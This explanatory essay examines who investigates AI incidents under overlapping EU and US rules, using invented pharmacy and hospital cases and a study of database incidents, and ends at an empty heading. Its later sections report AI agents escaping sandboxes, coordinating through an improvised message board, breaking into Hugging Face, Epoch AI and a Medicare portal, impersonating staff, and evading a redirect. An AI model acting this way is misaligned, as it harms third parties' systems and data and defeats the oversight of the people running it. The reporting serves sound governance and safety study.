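# Who investigates an AI incident when several regulators have a claim to it

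## What an AI incident is and what learning from one involves

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. The term covers events that have little else in common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists a $25.6 million financial scam, help with planning explosives attacks, explicit deepfakes, and a system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

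After such an event, somebody has to find out why it happened. Often several bodies could do this: the company that built the system, the company that used it, a sector regulator, a data protection regulator, and sometimes the police. They have different powers and reasons for investigating, so which of them leads may affect which causes are found and what gets fixed.

In an invented case, a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. The firm that trained the chatbot's language model is the developer ("provider" in EU law), and the pharmacy chain, which uses the system in its own work, is the deployer. A father asks the chatbot how much fever syrup to give his four-year-old. The answer is right for the standard syrup, but his bottle holds a newer version that is twice as strong. After two days of double doses, the child is in hospital.

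That is an AI incident under any definition. If a pharmacist had seen the exchange and phoned the father before the first spoonful, it would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose terms many writers on AI incidents use, requires actual harm for an incident and puts near misses in a separate class of "AI hazards", as Perset and Aranda (2024) explain in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can submit cases to, accepts near harm as well as harm, and includes unproven allegations.

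*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) classes an event as a near-harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this definition. If the robot detects its own odd movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't qualify, because the safeguard worked. Wei and Heim's wider definition, any event that could have led to harm but did not, seems to cover both cases. As a practical test, the guide treats an AI system as implicated in a harm unless the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. Being implicated does not mean that the system is solely to blame.

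These boundaries determine which events anyone monitors, reports and investigates. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that mature high-risk industries systematically watch for near misses, but that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Laws mostly use their own, narrower definitions.

### From report to repair

Four activities can follow an incident, and people often run them together under the name "incident reporting".

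Reporting means telling somebody with responsibility or oversight that something happened, even if the report is only two lines long and wrong about the cause. The father, the hospital or the pharmacy chain might do it. People's reports are still needed where there is automatic monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents.

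Investigating an incident means gathering evidence, which in the pharmacy case is what the father typed, what the chatbot answered, which documents it drew on and which model version was running. For AI agents, which carry out tasks by acting on their own, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that investigators have activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Public databases usually lack the sensitive parts of this evidence, such as an agent's written reasoning.

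Root-cause analysis is the use of evidence to identify the conditions that, if changed, would prevent a repeat, and corrective action is changing them. Some of these conditions are contributing factors, which made the incident more likely or worse but were not enough to cause it alone.

Any of these steps can happen without the next. An authority can collect reports without investigating them, an investigator can establish what a chatbot answered without learning why, and a sound analysis can go unused. Sidhu and colleagues warn that collecting information about incidents does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk. They also find no agreement on what a report is for. Under the European Commission's template, the reporter gives a likely cause early on and leaves the definitive root cause to a final report, while under the OECD's reporting framework the reporter indicates from the outset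 whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor.

### What an inquiry is for

On the night the child falls ill, the pharmacy chain needs to stop the harm. It can switch off every answer about doses within the hour, and it hardly needs to know the cause to do so. Punishment depends on whether somebody broke a rule, and who did. Compensation depends on what the family lost and who must pay, which may be an insurer that did nothing wrong. To prevent a repeat, investigators look for any condition that somebody could change, even if it broke no rule and nobody is to blame for it.

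Atherton and McGregor use "incident response" to cover investigating, containing, correcting, compensating, regulating and litigating. The single term is convenient in an archive, but the purposes it covers can conflict within a single inquiry. Wei and Heim, who reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries from nuclear power to pesticides, write that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability in practice, because the two goals tend to call for opposite designs. For example, if companies voluntarily report their own mistakes to a regulator that may fine them for what they report, they have a reason to stay silent. Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems, such as a voluntary channel for sharing safety information, modelled on the US aviation authority's, and another through which citizens can trigger an audit. A no-blame investigation applies the same idea to the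 inquiry itself by aiming only to prevent repeats and leaving punishment and compensation to other processes.

### Asking why, and knowing when to stop

One simple technique for root-cause analysis, which Toyota's factories made famous, is to ask "why" five times. It might go like this for the pharmacy.

1. Why did the child get a double dose? The chatbot gave the volume for the standard syrup, and the father had the strong one.
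2. Why did the chatbot give the volume for the standard syrup? It drew on a leaflet that was older than the strong version.
3. Why was the old leaflet there? The web team had loaded the whole archive, and no pharmacist had gone through it.
4. Why had no pharmacist gone through it? The chain's rules require a pharmacist's approval for printed medical advice, but not for website features.
5. Why do the rules leave out website features? Managers wrote them when the website showed only opening hours. Nobody reopened them before the launch, because the managers wanted the chatbot to cut calls to pharmacists before winter.

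Each answer suggests a different repair. Someone could delete the leaflet, have a pharmacist check the archive, rewrite the approval rule, or drop the winter target.

The questions can continue past the fifth answer, though. Why did the managers want fewer calls? Perhaps the chain cannot hire enough pharmacists, and the next "why" is about wages and health care funding. The causes also branch. Asking why the chatbot didn't check which bottle the father had leads to the developer, whose training may have rewarded complete answers over questions. Asking why the two strengths come in similar bottles leads to the manufacturer.

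Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on industrial safety, concluded that the facts do not determine where an analyst should stop looking for causes, so every analyst follows some stopping rule, usually an unspoken one. The search tends to end when the evidence runs out, the analyst finds a familiar kind of fault, or the analyst knows a remedy. He and the French psychologist Jacques Leplat proposed making use of this tendency. Their *Analysis of Human Errors in Industrial Incidents and Accidents* discusses how hard it is to identify "causes" and recommends reading accident reports for possible improvements instead.

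If Rasmussen is right, where an investigation stops depends on who is investigating, so honest investigators could record different causes for the same incident. The pharmacy's web team will probably stop at the leaflet, which it can delete quickly. A medicines regulator has reason to go on to the approval rule, because it can demand a new one. A lawyer for the family needs the first answer that shows a breach of duty by someone able to pay.

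A fixed scheme of categories can make the stopping rule less arbitrary. Ezell and colleagues describe one used in aviation, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that preceded it, the supervision, and the organisation. An analyst who has to fill in all four must look beyond the pilot's actions. Ezell and colleagues' own scheme for AI agents has three categories. System factors lie in the agent's training and design. Contextual factors lie in the task, the tools and the information the agent had to work with. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. They come closest to the harm, but the other two cause them. In the pharmacy case, the mix-up of the two syrups would be the cognitive error, the old leaflet would be a contextual factor, and a tendency to answer without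 asking would be a system factor.

Sorting causes this way is useful because different parties can act on different categories. Where a factor fits two categories, Ezell and colleagues advise using whichever one best helps to find a remedy. The scheme yields only hypotheses, which somebody must test against the logs, and even full access may not establish the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company could only suggest tentatively that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

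### Overlaps and gaps

The law determines which authorities may ask these questions. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) describes two choices a legislature makes when it assigns authority, which are whether to give a field to one agency or several and whether to cover all of the field or only part of it. Where two agencies have authority over the same matter, their jurisdictions overlap. Where no agency has authority, there is a gap that Gersen calls underlap.

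It is common for several regulators to share responsibility for the same area. According to Jotwell, an online review of legal scholarship, fifteen federal agencies have a role in American food safety. Jotwell also cites President Obama's quip that the Department of the Interior is in charge of salmon in fresh water and the Department of Commerce is in charge of them in salt water.

A medicines regulator, a consumer authority and a data protection authority might all claim authority over the pharmacy's chatbot. There could just as easily be a gap, if the medicines regulator regards the chatbot as a website and the consumer authority regards it as medicine. Gersen notes that doubt about whether two agencies both have authority is often also doubt about whether either does. A legislature might even leave the boundary between agencies vague on purpose, so that they build expertise to support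 their claims to authority.

### Who learns, and how much

Even if one of these bodies investigates well, someone still has to learn from the result. The web team learns if it starts checking the date on every leaflet. The company learns if it changes its approval rule, so that the lesson remains after the people in the web team leave. A regulator learns if it starts asking other pharmacies about their chatbots. The industry learns if competitors clear out their own archives without first harming a child, and the public learns if parents start reading the strength on the bottle.

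Learning at one of these levels does not guarantee it at the next. The American organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön observe in *Organizational Learning II* (1996) that organisations often know less than their members do. Social workers may know that their agency's official client categories miss what matters about the people they serve, while the agency keeps using them. Argyris and Schön's decisive test of whether an organisation has learned is whether it does something observable that is new to it, as when a telecommunications company redesigns its software maintenance procedures after a large network failure. By that test, if everyone at the pharmacy chain has read a report and agreed with it but the chain does nothing new, it has not yet learned.

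They also distinguish two depths of learning, which *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) explains with a thermostat. A thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit turns the heat on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. This is single-loop learning, because it corrects errors without changing the setting. Double-loop learning would mean questioning whether 68 degrees was the right setting. For the pharmacy, deleting the old leaflet is single-loop learning, while double-loop learning would mean asking whether a chatbot should give dosage information at all, or whether fewer calls to pharmacists was a sensible goal.

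Argyris holds that most organisations suppress the second kind, often without realising it. People correct errors readily enough, but find it much harder when doing so means questioning the objective or someone's competence, or getting a person or department into trouble. He describes a large newspaper whose top managers treated one another as rivals. They were sure that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would ease the tension. Argyris doubted it but helped them get the technical advice. A year later some errors had gone, but the new system hid the harder ones. The managers who had most opposed discussing their rivalry admitted that the system had made them less likely ever to discuss it.

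That is one adviser's account of one client, with no comparison case, so it shows how the suppression can work but gives little evidence of how common it is. Not every incident calls for the deeper kind of learning either, because sometimes an outdated leaflet is the whole problem. But the story suggests a difficulty in choosing an investigator. The pharmacy's own staff are most likely to find the leaflet quickly, but they may be the least willing to question a target that their managers set. An outsider can question the target more freely, but may never hear about the leaflet.

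People disagree about who should investigate an AI failure that falls under several laws and several departments of a company. Some favor the company, since it holds the logs and understands the system. Others want a public regulator to lead because it can compel evidence and order changes. A third group would give the inquiry to an independent board that assigns no blame, in the hope that people will tell it more. Supporters of public incident databases care less about who runs any single inquiry than about open records that let anyone look for patterns across cases.

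## How one failure falls under several laws and departments

The pharmacy's chatbot did one kind of harm to one child. When a failure does several kinds of harm, more authorities have a claim to it, as a second invented case shows.

A European hospital uses an AI system to rank the patients in its emergency department by urgency. A man with chest pain gets a low rank, waits four hours and dies. The hospital reviews the system's logs and finds that for months the system has ranked patients from one ethnic group below others with the same symptoms. It also finds that the developer has kept those logs, including patients' names and symptoms, on a server that anyone on the internet could read.

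### Five reports about one failure

No single EU law covers all of this. The AI Act applies to AI systems in general and sets extra requirements for those classed as "high-risk". The Medical Device Regulation applies to equipment for diagnosis or treatment, including software. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, and the NIS2 Directive covers the cybersecurity of essential services such as hospitals. If the ranking system runs on one of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, the company behind that model has a separate duty under the AI Act.

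The AI Act does not yet fully apply, so the table below shows these duties as they will stand once it does. The deadlines for high-risk systems come from the European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text of the reporting rule. The NIS2 deadlines come from the Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), and the deadlines for the largest models come from *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal.

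| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Who reports to whom | Main question | Root cause required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Developer to the national market surveillance authority | Did the AI system lead to the harm, and what is the developer doing about it? | In effect, yes: the developer must investigate and correct, and the draft template has a field for the root cause |
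| Medical Device Regulation | A death or serious decline in health that a device may have caused | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat | Manufacturer (here the developer) to the national device authority | Is the device safe, and does it work as intended? | Yes, through a final report on the manufacturer's investigation |
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Hospital to the data protection authority, and to the patients if the risk is high | Whose data got out, and what could follow? | No |
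| NIS2 | A significant incident affecting an essential service's systems or data | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | Hospital to the national cybersecurity response team or authority | How severe is it, and could it spread? | Yes: the final report gives the likely root cause or type of threat |
| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident with one of the largest general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Model's developer to the EU's AI Office | What part did the model play? | Yes, under the Code |

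The hospital must send its first warning within 24 hours, when it may know only that a server was open. The developer's report on the death can follow nine days later. None of the five laws clearly requires anyone to explain why a man with chest pain waited four hours without a nurse questioning his triage ranking. National patient safety rules may cover that, but they vary by country.

### How Article 73 divides the event

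The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four harms: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. The hospital incident involved two of these harms, since the man died and the system discriminated.

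An indirect link between the error and the harm is enough, as long as the harm would probably not have happened without the error. The European Commission's draft includes an example close to this case, in which a system wrongly classes a patient as low risk and a doctor therefore misses a condition that would have been easy to spot. The Commission excludes incidents that result from unexpected mistakes by the system's users, which gives a developer a reason to look closely at what the nurses did.

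Two paragraphs of Article 73 limit what a developer must report to the AI authority when another law already requires a report. Paragraph 9 covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and running the electricity supply, if the developer already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law. Paragraph 10 covers medical devices and their safety components. In both cases, the developer tells the AI authority only about the part of an incident that concerns fundamental rights and reports the rest to the other regulator.

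The official text gives medical devices their own paragraph, paragraph 10. It applies to every device, so nobody needs to decide whether the device rules are equivalent. The report goes to an authority that each member state chooses for the purpose, which need not be the usual one. This paragraph is easy to mix up with the one on Annex III systems, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), another law firm's guide, includes the medical-device rules among the equivalent regimes for those systems.

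The hospital's system could fall under either paragraph. In the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Annex III lists emergency triage systems by name. Software that ranks patients by medical urgency will often be a medical device too. If it is, paragraph 10 applies, so the man's death is reported to the device authority and the discrimination to the AI authority, even though the discrimination may well have caused the death.

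If the software is not a medical device, the answer depends on the developer's other duties. The hospital must report cybersecurity incidents under NIS2, but paragraph 9 applies to the developer, which may have no such duty. If it has none, the AI authority gets the full report, including the death, within ten days. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its developer declares, so the developer's description of its product may determine which authority learns of the death.

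The duty to report fundamental-rights infringements may not cover a failure that affects few people. The Commission wants reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, because it fears that authorities would otherwise receive too many reports that need no action. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity, and the hospital's system looks similar. But if the system runs in only one hospital, which saw sixty patients from the affected group, the developer could argue that sixty is not a large scale and not report the bias to the AI authority. If the same bias appeared in three or more countries at once, it could count as a widespread infringement, and the developer would have two days to report it.

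Existing and proposed measures bring together some of the information from these separate reports, but they do not determine who leads the inquiry. The market surveillance authority must pass fundamental-rights reports to the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality body, and national authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident. The draft template also has a field for other reports about the same event, which Freshfields expects to help authorities see how others are handling it. The Commission has separately proposed a single entry point, a portal for several of these reports.

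### Keeping the evidence as it was

On the night of the death, the developer's engineers might want to retrain the model, see whether the bias disappears and send the hospital the better version. That would help the next patient, but it could leave an investigator unable to reproduce the ranking the model gave the man who died.

Article 73 requires the developer to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The wording is nearly the same as in the Medical Device Regulation. The developer doesn't have to wait for permission, and Article 73 doesn't stop the hospital from switching the system off and ranking patients by hand.

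Read literally, the ban covers only investigations, so it might not apply to a simple repair. In its draft, the Commission interprets the ban more broadly, to include any change that could harm the authorities' assessment. Its examples are updating software or changing settings in the components involved, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and editing log files. Under that reading, the engineers would have to notify the authorities before releasing even an urgent fix. An email would be enough, but someone at the company would have to know about the rule when the fix is needed, even in the middle of the night.

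### When the system runs on somebody else's model

Suppose the developer built its ranking system on another company's large general-purpose model. Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The article does not set a deadline in days.

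The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, sets the reporting deadlines. According to act legal, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Submitting a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Signatories update it every four weeks, send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident and keep the records for at least five years.

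Under the Code, the company has to supply a root-cause analysis by the final report. The analysis should describe the model's outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The company must also report any related patterns from its monitoring, which can include near misses.

That is more than most incident laws require. It also works as a written version of the stopping rule Rasmussen described. An analyst who follows the clause will look at what the ranking system sent to the model, what came back, and why the model's safeguards didn't catch it. The clause does not clearly extend to the hospital's staffing or the contract between the two companies.

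A 2026 amendment to the AI Act gives the AI Office sole supervision of some systems built by the same company as their underlying model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) counts this wider enforcement role among the main changes. The AI Office also receives the Article 73 reports for these systems, which removes one overlap, but national authorities that want action have to ask the AI Office for it. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the legislature's published reasons for the amendment, the AI Office has up to four months to tell them whether it will act.

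Another recital concerns AI systems inside very large online platforms, which a separate EU law also regulates. Officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. So even where the Commission enforces both laws, it may not automatically be able to use information from one investigation in the other.

### What applies in December 2026

Much of this does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the recitals, the delay was needed because technical standards were not ready and governments had been slow to set up national authorities.

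The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III of the Act, but the reporting rule, Article 73, is in Chapter IX. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text it has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part. The most likely reading is that the duty to report is in force but almost nothing has to be reported under it yet, though a court could read the Act differently.

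The high-risk duties will apply to a system that was on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly. The same rule covers later copies of the same model, as long as the developer sold at least one copy before those dates. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, which could include a public hospital, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

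The National Law Review notes that the amendment did not delay the duties for the largest general-purpose models, so Article 55 applies now. The device, data protection and cybersecurity rules also apply. If the man with chest pain died this month, the authorities would probably receive reports about a faulty device and an open server, but the AI Act would probably not oblige anyone to report that the system had ranked one ethnic group too low.

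The Commission's guidance still seems to be a draft. The AI Act required the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission didn't publish the draft until 26 September, and it took comments until 7 November. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The draft leaves several overlaps for later, including those with the GDPR and with the rules for products such as toys and lifts. Its "large scale" test and its broad reading of the ban on alterations are therefore good evidence of what the Commission thinks, but they aren't settled law.

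### The American version

American law also splits the event, along different lines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, the most computationally expensive ones. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident", which Sidhu and colleagues set out:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
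- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth can apply before anyone has been harmed. The second has a high threshold because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A developer has 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The report must include a short, plain description of what happened, but it doesn't have to identify a root cause.

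New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test, which required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars in damage. The final version uses California's definition. When the law takes effect in January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The hospital's failure would probably trigger neither law. One man died, but nobody stole or lost control of a model, and a biased ranking is not a deception. Sector rules would cover most of it instead. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives manufacturers 30 days to report a death that their device may have caused. Hospitals have ten working days to report such a death to the FDA and the manufacturer. The leaked logs would come under a separate federal law on health records.

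For cars, the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered companies in 2021 to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was running within 30 seconds of impact. Under a 2025 amendment, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes. The order works well for its purpose because a crash is easy to recognise and nobody has to establish that the software caused it before reporting it.

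Whether the state laws apply depends on the model involved, while the sector rules depend on the harm done, so an AI failure can be reportable under both, one or neither. If a frontier model steered a car into a wall, NHTSA would be interested at once, but California's Office of Emergency Services would be interested only if the crash counted as a loss of control.

### Five departments, one failure

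Several teams at the ranking system's developer have to deal with the same event. Companies divide the work differently, but a fairly typical one would have teams for security, engineering, safety research, privacy and legal matters.

The security team would call the incident a data exposure. It would close the server, change the passwords, and search the access records to find out who read the logs and whether anyone copied them. Its work would end once no outsider could get in and it knew what had got out. It would not investigate the man's death unless someone had tampered with his ranking.

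The engineering department might not see an incident at all, because the system was running, answering quickly, and meeting its target for average accuracy. Once somebody points out the bias, the engineers compare versions until they find the update that made it worse. Many software companies then write a "blameless post-mortem", a review of what happened that avoids naming a culprit. The engineers consider the problem solved once they have restored the older version and added an automatic test that would catch the same fault.

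The safety researchers see a problem with what the model has learned. They invent pairs of patients who differ only in ethnicity and compare how the system ranks them. In the training data, they might find that the system learned to judge urgency from how quickly staff had seen past patients, and that this group had been kept waiting longer. Restoring the older version wouldn't satisfy them, because it learned from the same records. They would want the gap to close at every hospital, and they may never be quite sure that it has.

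The privacy team treats the incident as a personal data breach. It works out whose data the logs contained, helps the hospital inform the patients, and asks why the developer was storing names. It would prefer to have the logs deleted.

The lawyers treat the death as a possible court case. They work out which laws apply, approve what the company tells each authority, and order staff to keep every document. They may also commission the analysis themselves, so that it is more likely to fall under legal privilege, the rule that lets a client withhold certain communications with lawyers from courts and regulators. They consider the matter closed when the company has met every deadline and settled every claim.

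These aims conflict over the logs. The privacy team wants to delete them, the researchers need them to measure the bias, and the lawyers have told everyone to delete nothing. Under the Commission's draft, editing the logs would count as altering the system. The researchers also need to know each patient's ethnicity, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most data. The 2026 amendment helps a little by allowing more companies to process such data, under safeguards, to detect and correct bias.

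All five teams can also do good work and still miss a common cause. Imagine that, to meet the hospital's start date, the developer's managers had waived a review that would have covered both the training data and the way the system stored its logs. The security team would find an open server and the researchers would find a biased model, but neither would have much reason to look for a waived review. Somebody would have to compare the two findings and look for a link, and would need the company's records to do it. Sidhu and colleagues argue that companies should preserve organisational records, such as design decisions, approvals and escalation paths, as well as technical logs, because those records can reveal whether a management decision contributed.

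### Looking for the duties in real incidents

The hospital example is invented, so it cannot show how often real incidents fall under several regimes or whether anyone then follows the rules. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to measure this in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and kept those from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the governance of systems already in use. They then removed scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents.

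The coding checked each incident against nine provisions, using an automated keyword search and details such as how the incident came to light. Two provisions were from the AI Act, two from the GDPR and five from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American guide. For each provision that applied, the coding labelled the incident compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence to judge.

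In 77.1% of incidents, the study found no sign of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after a system's release. Among incidents serious enough for Article 73 to apply, 82.9% showed no sign of a report. Companies recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of cases, but usually after the harm and under outside pressure. The GDPR applied to 219 of the 480 incidents, and for 92.2% of those the public record contained too little information to judge compliance.

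In the coding, 47 incidents (9.8%) counted as non-compliant under two or more regimes. Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that having several sets of rules does not automatically provide a safety net. The figure of 219 incidents may be more useful here, since it suggests that in nearly half of the cases a data protection authority could have had a claim alongside an AI regulator, if both had had jurisdiction.

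Mumtaz and colleagues distinguish their "non-compliant" coding from a legal finding. Nobody had a duty to report under Article 73 before August 2026, and the guide is voluntary. The study also relies on public accounts, so it measures how often these practices are publicly visible. A company that privately sent its regulator a thorough report would look the same as one that sent nothing.

In their most striking result, Mumtaz and colleagues compare incidents by who noticed them. Companies' own monitoring caught only 24, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits brought the other 456 to light. Of the 24, 87.5% were at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule, against 5.3% of the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that 24 is a small number and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. A more basic problem is that the coding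 used the way an incident came to light as part of the evidence that monitoring existed, so an incident that monitoring had caught was almost bound to score well. The large gap is therefore weak evidence that monitoring makes companies follow the other rules.

The count of 24 is more informative, even though the database must miss many problems that companies fixed privately. If outsiders reveal most public incidents, a duty that starts when the developer "becomes aware" may start late.

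### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning tougher rules for AI, the Australian outlet Information Age reported in November 2026.

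Three months is longer than any of the first deadlines above, but it is hard to find one that clearly applied. OpenAI is a Californian company, so SB 53 is the obvious law to check. Nothing public suggests that the breach killed or injured anyone, involved stolen weights or came near the threshold for a catastrophe. The fourth trigger is a model deceiving its developer, and an agent can break into someone else's system without doing that.

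OpenAI has signed the European Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. An intrusion by OpenAI's own agent might count as a cyberattack, but the report would go to the AI Office in Brussels, and the Code doesn't require OpenAI to tell the Australian government.

Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations to notify the privacy regulator and the people affected when a data breach is likely to cause serious harm. Whether this breach met that test depends on what the agent reached. Even if it did, the duty to notify falls on the organisation that holds the data. Here that would be the agency responsible for the portal, which apparently did not know about the breach until September.

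## The case for letting the company investigate, and the Hugging Face breach

Until September, apparently only OpenAI could investigate the Medicare breach. This is common when an AI agent misbehaves. The company that runs the agent has the record of what it did, can run the same model again and employs the people who trained it. Everyone else may have only the traces the agent left on somebody's server.

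The main reason to let the company lead is that most of the evidence Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have is already on its machines. Its engineers know what the model normally does, so they can tell which oddities in a log matter. They can switch the model off the same day, without first persuading a court or a ministry that something is wrong. If the cause lies in the training, only they can change the training.

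The number of incidents is another reason to let the company investigate. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report from September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. Most may be trivial, but somebody has to look at them to find out, and a regulator is unlikely to have enough staff to do it.

A company that investigates itself may go easy on itself. Defenders of the company's role can reply that it could invite outsiders to check its work and pick people who understand the technology.

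### METR's proposal for inviting outsiders

On 28 July 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a plan for how such outsiders could work. In May it had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

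Under the plan, AI companies would log such incidents systematically and choose the most serious for a deeper investigation. Independent researchers would ideally lead that investigation, or at least review it in depth. The investigators would first establish what the agent did, which models took part and under what conditions, which safeguards were on, and how the agent's reasoning changed. They would also ask whether it tried to deceive people, whether several copies of the model colluded, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances.

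The researchers would then look for causes, asking whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would deal with the cause. To find out, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR would also like experiments in which the company removes part of the training data to see whether the behaviour goes away. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests narrower inquiries to give the public the basic facts sooner.

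The plan requires a lot from companies, but it relies on their consent. It also has a stopping rule of the kind Rasmussen described. Most of the questions concern the model and its training, so a team could answer them all without asking why a manager had ignored a warning.

### Two organisations that published their mistakes

Voluntary investigation worked fairly well in a smaller case. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, gave some agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for the answers, which did not exist, on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They tried to break into the site and posed as Epoch staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they noticed and went back to the real one twice.

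Both organisations published reports in November, though no regulator had required it. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* covers three events and concludes that the agents reached no private data. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) recounts that Trajectory described its own failures, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. An outsider who had only the agents' logs would probably have missed the medical leave. Epoch also proposed that companies testing agents should, at a minimum, get consent from anyone the test may affect, monitor the agents while it runs, and report fully afterwards.

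Neely grants that two reports are little evidence for a theory and that both organisations had reputations to protect. He thinks they stayed honest because each was certain the other would publish, a check that works only when the other side has noticed something.

Neely also compares such reports to Lloyd's Register, which judged the safety of ships long before governments did. But Lloyd's Register was paid for by insurers, who lost money when a ship sank. The comparison therefore supports outside inspectors with a stake in the truth more than shipowners who inspect their own ships.

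### What happened in July 2026

The Hugging Face breach is a harder test, because the company at fault was large, the harm was real and several parties investigated. Hugging Face runs a website that hosts AI models and datasets. In early July OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an internal research model it had trained to be especially persistent.

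In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program and retrieve a piece of hidden data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI left off many of the safeguards in the customer versions because it wanted to see the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are closed-off virtual computers, and did not intend them to reach the internet or one another.

Agents stuck on tasks, some of which were probably impossible, began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service. The notes grew into an improvised message board. Some agents got onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems and took login credentials and some private data.

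Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents, and on 20 July the two companies compared evidence. Two of the credentials OpenAI had found among the agents' files were ones Hugging Face had replaced after the theft. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

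### Four inquiries

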